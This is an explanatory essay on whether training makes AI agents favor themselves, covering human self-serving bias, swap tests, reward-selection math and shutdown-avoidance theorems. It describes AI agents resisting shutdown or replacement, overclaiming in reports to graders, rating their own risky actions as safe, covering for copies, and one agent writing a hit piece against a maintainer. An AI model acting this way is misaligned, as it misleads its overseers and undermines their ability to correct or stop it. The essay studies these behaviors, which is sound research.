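# Whether training makes AI agents favor themselves

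## Egocentric bias in people, and what would count as it in an AI agent

Egocentric bias is the tendency to see events from one's own position and to give oneself too much weight in them. People overrate their own work, take credit more readily than blame, and protect themselves when threatened. The same tendencies would matter in language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because companies now use these models to grade answers, approve computer code and check the models' own actions. An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as an email account or a code editor, often over many steps. Whether training makes such agents favor themselves is a question about behavior and its causes, and it can be answered without deciding whether models have feelings.

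One example comes from *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), which used a simulated office where an AI assistant processes company email, faces the threat of replacement, and can forward confidential documents to outsiders. The researchers asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 to score the risk of these disclosures from 0 to 10. It gave some disclosures a 9 or 10 when the user presented them in a fresh conversation, but a 0 when the same disclosures appeared in the conversation as its own earlier actions. Swings in the opposite direction were five to ten times less frequent.

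Most observers would say a person who did this was making excuses. It is too early to say the same of a model, because the low score might come from a general tendency to stay consistent with earlier text, from training that rewarded favorable self-reports, or from something inside the model that marks the action as its own. Psychologists faced a similar difficulty fifty years ago.

### What psychologists found

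In 1979 Michael Ross and Fiore Sicoly asked husbands and wives separately how much responsibility each bore for various household activities. The couples' shares tended to add up to more than 100%, even for discreditable activities such as causing arguments. Greenwald (1980) recounts in *The Totalitarian Ego* that Ross and Sicoly also studied group work, where people remembered their own contributions best and accepted more responsibility for the joint product than the other members gave them. *On the Genesis of Inflated (and Deflated) Judgments of Responsibility* (2006) attributes part of the error to attention. People who estimated their share of a joint effort concentrated on what they had done and thought less about everyone else.

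Self-serving attribution means crediting oneself for success while blaming circumstances or others for failure. It is a more flattering bias than overclaiming responsibility for both the dishes and the quarrels. Greenwald describes a 1967 experiment by Johnston that isolates it well. Subjects believed they were half of a two-person team on a tracking task, and they learned only the team's score. They took credit for good scores and laid most of the blame for poor ones on their partner. When the feedback was "average", they tended to conclude that they had done better than average and their partner worse.

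The self-serving bias is large. Mezulis, Abramson and colleagues (2004) pooled 266 studies, and Coalson, in an honors thesis, gives their average as d = 0.96, or almost one standard deviation. Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues (2019), using data from more than 950,000 participants, found an effect of 0.78 on a similar scale for people's habit of rating themselves better than average. Shepperd, Malone and Sweeny (2008), in *Exploring Causes of the Self-serving Bias*, report that the self-serving bias is weaker in Eastern than in Western cultures, and weaker in people who are depressed or have low self-esteem.

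Greenwald used such results to describe the self as a dishonest historian. In his account, people see themselves as central to events, take credit for good outcomes, deny responsibility for bad ones, and resist changing their minds. When they do change their minds, they misremember what they used to think. In an experiment by Bem and McConnell, students wrote an essay against an opinion they had given a week earlier. Their opinions moved by about 10 points on a 60-point scale, and they then misremembered their old opinions by about the same amount, as though they had always held the new ones.

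### Motives or information

The older explanation was that people judge in their own favor because they want to think well of themselves. Dale Miller and Michael Ross challenged it in a 1975 review, arguing that the bias could arise without that motive. People usually intend and expect to succeed, so they credit success to their own effort and look for an outside cause when they fail. Kunda (1990) later described the most damaging criticism of the motivational view as the claim that every experiment supposedly showing motivated reasoning could also be explained in purely cognitive terms.

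Studies have found evidence that both motives and expectations contribute to self-serving bias. People make more self-serving attributions about a test when they hear that its validity is well established than when they hear that it is new and unproven, which fits a motivational explanation because more self-worth is at stake. Expectations also matter. Early studies found a stronger bias in men, but women showed the stronger bias on tasks where women expected to excel and men expected to do badly. Anderson and Slusher (1986) proposed modeling the process instead of treating the two explanations as rivals. In their account, a motive influences which knowledge a person draws on, and the person uses that knowledge to pick a cause. Shepperd and colleagues wrote in 2008 that researchers had come to regard the choice between the explanations as a false dichotomy.

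Greenwald had meanwhile offered a different kind of explanation, which bears most directly on AI. He drew an analogy with biological evolution, in which a way of organizing knowledge persists if it helps to preserve itself. A library that changed its cataloging scheme every time someone improved it would lose track of its books, and a mind that revises itself slowly may likewise have an advantage over one that does so quickly. A bias can therefore become common because it survives, without anyone wanting it. The hypothesis that training selects for models that favor themselves is close to this explanation, with a training run in place of the nervous system and reward in place of survival.

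One argument against the analogy with people is that models have not faced the competitive pressures that made self-regard useful to organisms. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, list this among the reasons to expect no self-love in a model. They also explain why a model that prefers its own writing may not be favoring itself. The writing may really be better, its wording may be more familiar to the model, or the model may write in a style it regards as good, as a person might emulate an admired author. The dispute over whether motive or information explains egocentric bias in people therefore applies to models too.

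### How a model is made

Developers build a model in stages, and each stage could introduce a bias toward the self or remove one.

In pretraining, developers feed a neural network an enormous amount of text. At each point the network assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a training algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. After trillions of tokens, the network can continue almost any kind of text, including boasts, excuses and pleas for one's life, because people wrote most of what it learned from.

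At this point the model doesn't consistently write as one speaker. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train it further to imitate example responses, most of them in the voice of a helpful assistant. Some of these examples come from people and many from other models.

Preference training uses judgments of which response is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The language model then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. In either method, a language model that scores or compares responses, called a model judge, can replace the people, so a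 model may be trained on the judgments of related models.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model makes many attempts at a math or coding problem, a program checks each answer, and the algorithm raises the probability of the attempts that passed. Because the algorithm reinforces the whole attempt, a habit shared by the successful attempts can spread even if it did nothing to make them succeed. Agentic training applies the same method to long tasks, such as fixing a bug in a large program, where the model reads files, runs commands and sees the results over many steps. The model often receives a reward only at the end of the task.

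Reinforcement learning is usually on-policy, meaning the model learns from outputs it has just produced, whereas in SFT it learns from outputs from elsewhere. Developers also save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, which let researchers see when a behavior first appeared.

### Three behaviors and where they might come from

Self-preference is a model judge's tendency to favor its own answers more than their quality warrants. By this definition, a strong model that picks its own answers because they are right is not biased.

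An agent may also excuse its own actions. Self-attribution bias, the subject of the office example, is a model's tendency to rate an action as safer or more correct when the conversation presents it as the model's own. Self-serving attribution means the same thing here as in psychology. For example, an agent might credit its own plan when a task succeeds and blame a faulty tool when the task fails.

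Self-preservation is behavior that resists shutdown, replacement or modification. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) use "self" to mean the agent's operational identity in a given context and make no claim about consciousness.

Any of these behaviors could come from imitation of human text, from selection by reward, or from reasoning about the task at hand, and a single incident rarely shows which. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026) describes one such incident. Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the widely used Python plotting library matplotlib, had closed a code change that an AI agent submitted. The issue was open only to human contributors, according to PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* (2026). The agent replied with a link to a blog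 post it had written against Shambaugh (Willison, 2026).

The agent may have written the post in imitation of the many angry pieces online by people whose work was rejected. Training may also have rewarded agents for persisting until their work was accepted. Or the agent could have reasoned that pressuring the maintainer would help get its change accepted, which was its task. The person running the agent may have given it instructions that encouraged conflict. The post is alarming, but it is weak evidence that the agent placed any special value on itself.

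The explanations make different predictions. A bias that comes from imitation should already be present in the pretrained model, before any reward, and should vary with the kind of character the prompt sets up. If training selects for the bias, because outputs that show it earn more reward or because training copies them more often, the bias should strengthen from checkpoint to checkpoint and stop strengthening when the reward no longer favors it.

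An agent might favor itself because it reasons that doing so will help it complete its task. This reasoning underlies instrumental convergence, a thesis developed by Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom. It holds that agents with many different goals would pursue the same means, such as staying in operation, because an agent achieves nothing once it is switched off. An agent that resists shutdown for this reason should stop resisting when shutdown no longer endangers the task, for instance because a capable successor will finish it. Self-favoring can also have several causes at once. For example, pretraining might supply a habit that reward then strengthens.

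### The swap test

Asking a model whether it wants to survive reveals little, because preference training can teach it to deny any such wish. A better tool is the swap test, which holds an item fixed and changes only whose it is. Write J(x, own) for a model's rating of item x when x counts as the model's own, and J(x, other) for its rating when x counts as someone else's. For a judge that responds to the item alone,

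J(x, own) − J(x, other) = 0.

The item is the same on both sides of the comparison, so its quality, length and style can't explain a difference. Psychologists can rarely run such a test on people, because people know who they are and what they did. It is easier to run on models, and Lehr and colleagues could do so by telling a model that it was a competitor's product.

Khullar and colleagues make an action look like the model's own by moving it from the user's message into the model's turn. They separately vary which model actually produced the action, to check whether position alone explains the lower risk scores. If it did, another model's action placed in that turn would get the same reduction as the model's own, but its reduction is smaller.

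Migliarini and colleagues test for self-preservation by swapping the model's role. The model sees test scores for a deployed system and for a candidate replacement that scores higher on average, by at most five percentage points. It must recommend keeping the deployed system or replacing it, once in the role of the deployed system and once in the role of the candidate.

| Answer as the deployed system | Answer as the candidate | Interpretation |
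|---|---|---|
| Upgrade | Upgrade | Consistent: the gain justifies the switch |
| Keep | Keep | Consistent: the gain is too small |
| Keep | Upgrade | Self-preservation bias |
| Upgrade | Keep | Self-deprecation, mostly noise |

This design works without anyone having to know whether the upgrade is a good idea. Switching has drawbacks that may outweigh a small gain, but the answer should not depend on who gives it. A perfectly consistent model would never show the self-preserving reversal. A model that answered by coin flip would show it in a quarter of the scenarios and the self-deprecating reversal in another quarter. Migliarini and colleagues describe the self-deprecating reversal as extremely rare, so noise cannot be the main explanation for the self-preserving ones.

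Role-play is harder to rule out. The prompt assigns the model the role of one system or the other, and the model may argue for that system as a lawyer argues for a client. Migliarini and colleagues add a neutral role, in which the model judges as a disinterested third party. Comparing the answers shows which of the two partisan ones differs from the neutral one, but the difference could still come from role-play.

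Swap tests can also miss a bias. If a model favors its own phrasing regardless of the name attached to it, changing the name won't change its ratings. The test will then show zero bias, even though the model still rates its own answers too highly.

### What evidence each claim needs

Showing that a behavior exists is the easiest step, but even that requires a standard independent of the model, such as problems whose answers a program can check. Without one, researchers can't tell whether a model prefers its own answers because it is biased or because they are better.

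Researchers need a swap test to show that the behavior depends on the self. It is better to run several that mark ownership in different ways, because an effect that appears with only one wording may be caused by that wording.

It is harder still to show that a model has a self-favoring representation, meaning an internal state that marks something as the model's own and makes the model treat it better for that reason. Researchers can often train a simple classifier on a network's internal activity to read out some fact, such as whether the model wrote a given text. This shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. To show that the state causes the favoritism, researchers have to intervene on it. Weakening the state should reduce the favoritism, strengthening it while the text stays the same should increase it, and judgments that don't involve ownership should not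 change. If the same intervention changed both how a model grades its own answers and how much it resists replacement, that would be some evidence for a single representation of the self. Otherwise, these behaviors may be unrelated habits.

The hardest claim to prove is that training selected for the bias, because examining a finished model doesn't reveal how the bias arose. Comparing checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning helps, but training also changes a model's ability, its confidence and the length of its answers, and any of these changes could produce the bias as a side effect. A convincing experiment would train two copies of one checkpoint on the same tasks, with rewards that differ only in whether self-favoring outputs earn more. If selection causes the bias, it should grow only in the copy rewarded for it.

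Such a result would not show whether the model represents a self. If graders reward confidence, training could produce a model that defends whatever it has just written without internally representing the text as its own. The model would resemble the people in Miller and Ross's account, who take credit for their successes without wanting to flatter themselves.

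## How reward could select for an agent that favors itself

When training selects by reward, simple mathematics gives an exact condition for a habit to grow. This condition is easy to apply to what an agent reports about its own work, but much harder to apply to whether the agent keeps itself running. Arguments about self-preservation have mostly relied on theorems about ideal agents, and researchers disagree about what those theorems imply for trained ones.

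### When a trait grows

A policy is a model's rule for choosing outputs. In RLHF, developers usually look for the policy that maximizes

average reward − β × drift from the starting policy.

Drift here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(new probability ÷ starting probability) over the new policy's outputs. The number β sets how heavily training penalizes drift, so a small β lets reward shape the policy more strongly.

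At the best policy, moving a sliver of probability from one output to another gains nothing. The quantity r − β × log(new probability ÷ starting probability), where r is an output's reward, must therefore be the same for every output. Rearranging gives

new probability = starting probability × exp(r/β) ÷ Z,

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. If one output earns d more than another, training multiplies the odds between them by exp(d/β).

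Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, used this formula to explain why RLHF can make models more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to endorse a user's false beliefs. They proved that for any bounded measure of behavior g,

average of g after training − average of g before = Cov(g, exp(r/β)) ÷ Z,

where the covariance is over the starting policy's outputs for a given prompt. (Their own β is the inverse of the one here.) So a trait grows exactly when it covaries with exp(r/β), the weight that training puts on an output.

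If an output either has a trait or lacks it, training changes the trait's share of outputs by p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) ÷ Z. Here p is the trait's starting share, m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of outputs with and without it, and Z is the average weight of all outputs. If the starting model never shows the trait, p is zero and reward can't amplify it. Under mild selection pressure, whether the trait spreads depends only on whether outputs with it earn more reward on average. Under strong pressure, a few very high-scoring outputs can raise m₁ enough for the trait to spread even though it lowers the average reward.

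Shapira and colleagues also tested whether selecting for reward changes sycophancy in the predicted direction. They took many questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer. For each, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. They then had a model write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of candidates grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreeing responses had scored higher and fell on the rest.

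The theorem holds for any bounded g, so it applies to overclaiming and refusing to stop as well as to sycophancy. The measurements, however, show only that reward models often favor agreement with the user. The claim that rewards are also higher for outputs that favor the model is an inference, and someone has to measure that separately for each kind of reward.

### Reports that overclaim

Suppose an agent writes a report at the end of each task, and 10% of its reports overclaim, such as by saying that the tests passed when the agent never ran them. A grader who reads only the report gives overclaiming reports a score of 0.6 and the others 0.4, and β is 0.1. The odds of overclaiming start at 1 to 9. Training multiplies them by exp(0.2/0.1) = e², or about 7.4, which raises the odds to 0.82, so about 45% of reports now overclaim.

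Now suppose the grader checks some reports against the log of what the agent did, and this cuts the average reward for overclaiming to 0.3. The odds of overclaiming shrink by a factor of e, and its share falls to about 4%. The starting model and the tasks are the same in both cases. The table shows how the final share depends on β when plain reports earn 0.4.

| β | Overclaims earn 0.6 | Overclaims earn 0.3 |
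|---|---|---|
| 1 (weak pressure) | 12% | 9% |
| 0.1 | 45% | 4% |
| 0.05 (strong pressure) | 86% | 1.5% |

Random spot checks are much better than a thorough check that always misses the same kind of overclaim. If the grader catches a random half of overclaims and gives those zero, overclaims earn 0.3 on average, less than the 0.4 for plain reports. Now suppose the grader always misses the same half, perhaps because those overclaims concern something the log doesn't record. That half earns 0.6 every time and the other half earns nothing. The average is still 0.3, but the share of overclaiming rises to about 29%, nearly all of it the kind the grader misses.

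One remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward of any output that shows the trait. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops a trait from growing, which is β × log(m₁/m₀) in the notation used here. In the original example, this penalty is 0.2, the same as the advantage that overclaiming had. But the penalty requires a reliable way to detect the trait, and a model trained against an unreliable detector may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

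Self-praise can spread even when the reward comes from a program that checks answers. Such a reward looks safer because praise doesn't make a proof correct, but training can also reinforce praise that accompanies correct answers. Suppose a model solves 20% of its problems, and praises its own solution in half of the correct attempts and a tenth of the wrong ones. It then praises itself 18% of the time. If training raises its success rate to 90%, it praises itself 46% of the time, although the praise had no effect on the reward. In the ideal solution, the model still praises only a tenth of its wrong answers, so the increase is harmless. A real network doesn't learn each case separately, so it may also start to praise its wrong answers more often.

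These calculations describe an idealized optimum. Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited preference data and a policy that can represent any behavior, whereas real training stops early and uses a network with limited capacity. The formula is therefore better at predicting the direction in which a habit will change than the size of the change.

Reward also applies to outputs, not to the reasons behind them. An agent in training reports almost entirely on its own work, so a habit of praising its own work earns the same reward as a habit of praising any work it reports on. Selection for a self-favoring representation would need tasks where the two habits produce different outputs, such as ones where the agent reviews both its own work and other people's, and a higher reward when the agent goes easy on its own. Graders that favor a model's own style could supply such a reward, which is one reason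 to worry about training models on the judgments of related models.

### Why an ideal agent would stay switched on

The case for instrumental convergence doesn't start from training. Omohundro illustrates it in *rational agents have universal drives* (2013) with a chess robot whose only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. A robot that picks whichever action leads to the most expected wins will try to stop anyone from unplugging it, even though nobody gave it a goal of survival.

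The argument requires that the robot cares about future wins, understands that unplugging would end them, has some way to prevent it, and has no other goal that weighs against doing so. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that people tend to assume an agent will pursue something because it would help the agent reach its goals. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

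*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes the argument. It models the world as a Markov decision process, which consists of a finite set of states, the actions available in each, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. A reward function assigns a number to every state. An optimal policy collects as much reward as possible over time, usually with a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

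They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to collect reward from there on, across many possible reward functions:

power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)].

V(s) is the most reward an agent can collect starting from state s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s now. The definition of power subtracts R(s) from V(s) because the agent can no longer influence R(s). Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A shutdown state, which the agent can never leave, has power 1/2, the average of one random draw. A state from which the agent can either stay put or move to one other state and stay there has power 2/3, because the agent can choose the better of two draws.

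The theorem describes which policies are optimal for "most" reward functions. Turner and colleagues define "most" without guessing which rewards are likely, by taking a reward function and considering every way of reshuffling its values among the states. If one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, the larger set is optimal under at least as many of the reshuffled functions as the smaller one. Shutdown is a single outcome that rules out all the others, so optimal policies tend to avoid it.

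Suppose an agent can either shut down or stay on, and staying on lets it settle into any one of three other outcomes. The rewards for the four outcomes are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, and the agent maximizes its long-run average reward. Each outcome is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the agent shuts down one time in four and stays on three times in four. Counting the possible arrangements gives the same answer, because four different rewards can be assigned to the outcomes in 24 ways, and shutdown gets the highest reward in six of them.

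The agent in this example doesn't dislike shutdown, since it avoids ending up in any given outcome three times in four. Shutdown differs from the other outcomes only in being irreversible. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot in a room, which tends not to idle forever in one particular spot but may well pass through it. Because the robot can't pass through shutdown and continue, it tends to avoid shutdown entirely. In their Pac-Man example, a ghost is about to catch the player on the left, and most reward functions make it better to go right, even though most of them look nothing like the game's actual score.

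Turner and colleagues conclude that agents of this kind would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could. They acknowledge that they proved their results only for optimal policies in finite, fully observable worlds, and that AI designers don't choose rewards at random.

### Objections to the counting

Thorstad questions how the theorem counts outcomes. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can enter but never leave, where it does only harmless internal work such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, entering Dreamland is optimal for most reward functions by the same theorem. In the small case above, replacing the single shutdown state with nine Dreamland states would be enough. The best of the twelve outcomes would then be in Dreamland three times in four, so the agent would choose to be harmless that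 often.

Thorstad argues that if that conclusion is right, the danger is easy to fix. If it is wrong, that is probably because a sophisticated agent would see that all the Dreamland states are much the same and value them alike. But then the number of states in a model is a poor guide to what agents will value, and the original argument about shutdown relied on that number.

The objection is strong, because real options don't come with a natural count, and similar outcomes usually have similar value to an agent.

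Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, asks what rational choice alone implies about an agent with randomly selected desires. Gallow finds a bias toward choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's current desires, or allow more choices later. There is no general bias toward the other items on Bostrom's list of convergent goals, such as acquiring resources. Between any two fixed courses of action, random desires are equally likely to favor either one.

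This is compatible with the three-in-four result. Shutdown is better than any given one of the three alternatives half the time, but it is better than all three only a quarter of the time, and an agent that stays on can pick the best of them. If a lottery instead decided which of the three outcomes the agent got, and the rewards came from a symmetric distribution such as a bell curve, staying on would be better only half the time. The bias toward staying on comes entirely from the choices the agent expects to have afterwards. A model that expects to keep answering whatever users send it has few such choices, so, by this argument, it has little reason to resist shutdown.

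*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) defends a limited version of instrumental convergence that doesn't depend on counting states. It measures an agent's power by the range of probability distributions over outcomes that the agent can bring about. Suppose a surviving agent could always do nothing, with the same result as if it had been destroyed. Then survival offers everything that destruction offers and usually more, so it is at least as good as destruction for any goal and better for many. Dreamland doesn't affect this argument, which depends only on one set of options containing the other.

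The weak point is the assumption that an agent gives up nothing by surviving. An agent that resists shutdown may fail and lose its users' trust, or succeed and leave its task in a worse state. Tarsney proves that when each option rules out something the other allows, no general ranking by power can predict what an agent with unknown goals will choose. For example, an agent might face four possible outcomes and have two options. One option lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the others with a probability of 1/3 each. The other lets it raise any one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving the rest at 1/6 each. An agent that likes three outcomes and hates the fourth prefers to rule out the bad one, because that guarantees a good result, while the other option gives only a 5/6 chance of one. If the agent likes only one outcome, it prefers to boost that outcome, which gives it a 1/2 chance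 instead of 1/3. Since the two agents choose different options, no single ranking of the options by power predicts both choices.

Tarsney makes an exception for agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, since the ability to bring about almost anything is useful for almost any goal. The thesis may have little predictive value in a world with many strong rivals, where trying to seize power takes a lot of resources and is risky. Tarsney also doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems will be close to random.

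### From ideal agents to trained ones

Trained agents are rarely optimal, but *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the result to retargetable decision-makers, a much broader class. An agent is retargetable if changing its goal can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. When there are more ways to redirect it toward staying on than toward shutting down, most of its possible goals lead it to stay on, even if it pursues them imperfectly. This doesn't show what any particular agent will do, because, as *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out, the result is still about most possible goals.

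Thorstad illustrates the same point with a person who could either help an old woman across the street or rob her. The person might value helping highly and robbing very little. Swapping those values would produce a robber, but the person's honesty isn't luck, because upbringing doesn't assign values at random. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates more swaps that produce a criminal, but it doesn't make crime more likely. Training is likewise supposed to make some goals far more likely than others.

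The most direct reply is *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023), which considers only goals that are compatible with training, meaning reward functions under which everything the agent did in training was the best thing to do. Many different goals can be compatible with the same training. In the video game CoinRun, for example, developers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far end, so reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level were both compatible with its training. When the developers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

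Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or move on to states it has never visited. If a training-compatible goal makes shutdown the best action, they can swap its reward for shutdown with its reward for any unfamiliar state that the agent could keep returning to. The agent avoids shutdown under the resulting goal, which is just as compatible with training because the swap doesn't change any reward in training. With n such states, each goal under which the agent shuts down has at least n counterparts under which it doesn't. The agent therefore avoids shutdown under at least n/(n + 1) of the goals, which is again three in four when there are three states.

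This shows that good behavior in training doesn't guarantee good behavior afterwards. But the proof assumes that training picks a goal at random from the compatible ones, and that the agent can't reach any familiar state from the new situation. Under these assumptions, an agent trained to stop on command in a thousand different settings would be no more likely to stop in the next one than an agent without that training. Real networks generalize from what they have learned, sometimes badly, as in CoinRun, but not at random. A random choice of goal seems an especially poor approximation for a language model, which has read a great deal about machines and shutdown before it receives any reward. Krakovna and Kramar list their assumptions and call for work on how likely they are to hold.

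The theorems don't address whether training ever rewards an agent for avoiding shutdown. An episode is one attempt at a task, from the first instruction to the final reward. If nothing interrupts the agent during its episodes, it never resists an interruption, so reward can't directly select for resistance. The chess robot might work out that it would lose games if someone unplugged it, but training never rewarded it for acting on that conclusion.

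Suppose that some episodes include a message telling the agent to stop, and that the agent carries on in 2% of those cases. Carrying on lets it finish the task, which earns 0.4 more on average than stopping. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of carrying on by e⁴, or about 55, and the share rises from 2% to about 53%. If developers instead gave full reward for stopping promptly, the difference in reward would disappear, and training would no longer select for carrying on. Task designers therefore largely determine whether reward selects for resistance.

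An agent could also learn to resist shutdown indirectly. Training on long tasks rewards agents for getting around obstacles such as broken tools and missing files, and an agent might come to treat a shutdown script as one more obstacle. Only experiments can show whether the habit spreads this way. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) found that such reasoning became more common early in one model's reinforcement learning and then fell below its starting level.

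*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes another indirect route. A model with broad goals that its developers didn't intend might behave well during training because it expects them to penalize bad behavior. The reward for behaving well then reinforces those goals. The covariance condition suggests a limit to this argument. If a model with unintended goals and a model with the intended ones behave identically in training, they earn the same reward, so selection doesn't favor either. Which goals the model ends up with then depends on how common each set was at the start and how easily the network learns it.

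### When a model starts to aim at reward

The unintended goal could be reward itself. A model with this goal, a reward-seeker, habitually reasons about how its work will be graded and acts accordingly. A model can also learn to do what earns reward without thinking about reward, much as someone can pick up good table manners without thinking about approval.

*Physics of RL* presents a toy model of when training would produce a reward-seeker. The model divides attempts at a task into those that reason about reward and those that rely on task-specific skills, and gives each kind its own skill level. Whichever kind earns more reward becomes more frequent, and each improves faster the more often the agent uses it. With a single type of task, reward-seeking can become dominant if it works better from the start and the task-specific skills don't catch up too fast. It can also become dominant from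 an equal start if it improves much faster.

Adding more types of task changes the outcome because of transfer, the extent to which practice on one task helps with another. Asking what the grader will check can help on almost any task, while a trick for fixing one kind of bug may be useless elsewhere. If reward-seeking is more effective on average than specific skills and transfers at least as well, it eventually takes over as the variety of tasks grows. The rarer it is at the start, the more variety this takes. In the simulations, the relationship is close to a straight line when both are plotted on logarithmic scales.

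The post describes its assumptions as unrealistic. For instance, it assumes that getting better at a task in the ordinary way doesn't help the reward-seeking attempts at all, although a model that has worked out what the grader rewards still has to be able to do it. One commenter objected that the post leaves out how much training each approach takes to learn. If reward-seeking only works by drawing on specific skills, improving those skills further may take less training. The post's useful prediction is that the variety of training tasks matters, which researchers could test by training copies of one model on narrower and broader sets of tasks. The same reasoning would apply to a self-favoring habit only if the habit increased reward across many kinds of task. Overclaiming might do so wherever graders rely on the agent's own reports.

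### Reward for whom?

A reward-seeker also needs some notion of whose reward counts. It might care only about reward for the current episode, or about reward for a wider "self", such as every copy of the model that runs on the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts). This difference greatly affects how the agent approaches self-preservation and how it treats its copies.

| Situation | Seeks reward for this episode | Seeks reward for all copies |
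|---|---|---|
| Someone tries to shut it down before the task is graded | Resists if finishing would earn more | Resists if that helps the copies overall |
| Developers plan to retire the model after grading | Has no reason to object | Has a reason to object |
| It can earn reward by reporting that another copy cheated | Reports it | May cover for the copy |
| It can make the grader more lenient in later episodes | Has no reason to bother | Has a reason to try |

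An agent could aim to earn the most reward in its own episode or the most for all its copies. Only the second agent would show much of what people usually mean by self-preservation. But training on reward may do little to select one over the other. When each episode runs separately, an agent earns the most for all its copies by earning the most in each episode, so both agents do the same things and get the same reward.

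Training can select against the wider aim only where episodes affect one another. Suppose that in 1% of episodes the agent can help another copy by giving up 0.1 of its own reward. An agent with the wider aim then loses an average of 0.001 per episode. If the same aim governs every episode and β is 0.1, training reduces the odds of the wider aim by a factor of e^0.01, or about 1%. If half of all episodes offered such a chance, the odds would fall by about 40%. Training in which copies check one another's work, or share a large coding project but earn separate rewards, would therefore select against the wider aim more strongly than today's mostly separate episodes do.

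A model with the wider aim might avoid even that pressure by realizing that training will change it if it helps its copies, and holding back until training ends. It would then earn as much reward as a model that cares only about the current episode. This takes foresight and consistency, and any slip would lower its reward. The extra reasoning could also slow the model down, which would matter if training penalized long answers. But the two aims are so similar that a small change to the network might turn either into the other, so a model could move between them without much effect on its reward.

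Reward separates the two aims only weakly, so a model's aim may depend on how it represented itself before reinforcement learning. People usually write about an AI model as a single thing, however many copies are running, and developers often train a model to keep one stable character across conversations. Both could lead a model to identify with all of its copies. If the model then develops reward-seeking, it may start with the wider aim, and training on separate episodes would do little to narrow it.

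## How much model judges favor their own answers

Developers use model judges to compare models and to supply rewards in preference training, so a judge that favors its own answers can distort both the comparisons and the rewards. Early studies found that model judges often chose their own answers over other models'. Better measurements have since shown that most of this apparent bias has other causes, although some judges still favor themselves on some tasks.

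### Counting votes

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on summaries of news articles. They showed a model two summaries of the same article, one of its own and one by another model or a person, without saying who wrote them. They asked which was better and recorded the probability that the model gave to each option. A probability of 0.5 would mean no preference.

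Swapping the order of the two summaries reversed GPT-4's choices 25% of the time, GPT-3.5's 58% and Llama 2's 89%, so Llama 2 was mostly choosing by position. Panickssery and colleagues therefore asked every question in both orders and averaged the results. The models still tended to favor their own summaries, most strongly when a person had written the alternative.

The study had no human ratings to show which summaries were better, but its test for self-preference didn't need them. If two models judge alike and GPT-4 gives its own summary 0.7 against GPT-3.5's, then GPT-3.5 should give its own only 0.3. Instead, the two scores added up to more than 1 for every pair of models.

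This resembles the husbands and wives whose claimed shares of the housework added up to more than 100%, but poor judgment can also push a total above 100%. Suppose GPT-4's summary is clearly better and GPT-4 gives it 0.9. If GPT-3.5 can't tell which is better and guesses, it gives its own summary 0.5. The total is 1.4, although neither model favors itself.

Panickssery and colleagues pointed out that a model can prefer text it wrote without recognizing the text as its own. They did not claim that the models have a notion of self.

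### When a judge is right to choose itself

A model that solves most problems correctly should usually choose its own answers over a weaker model's. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separates this justified preference from bias by using tasks with checkable answers: math problems, multiple-choice factual questions, and short coding tasks. Eleven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families compared their own answers with those of seven other models. The better problem solvers chose their own answers more often and judged more accurately.

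The most informative cases are those where exactly one of the two answers is correct. In such cases on math problems, when the model Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer, that answer was right about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time.

Both figures can be high because a strong model makes few mistakes. Suppose a model gets 95 problems right and 5 wrong, and chooses its own answer on 93 of the problems it got right and 4 of those it got wrong. It is then justified in 96% of the cases where it chooses its own answer (93 of 97), but it also chooses its own answer on 80% of the problems it got wrong (4 of 5).

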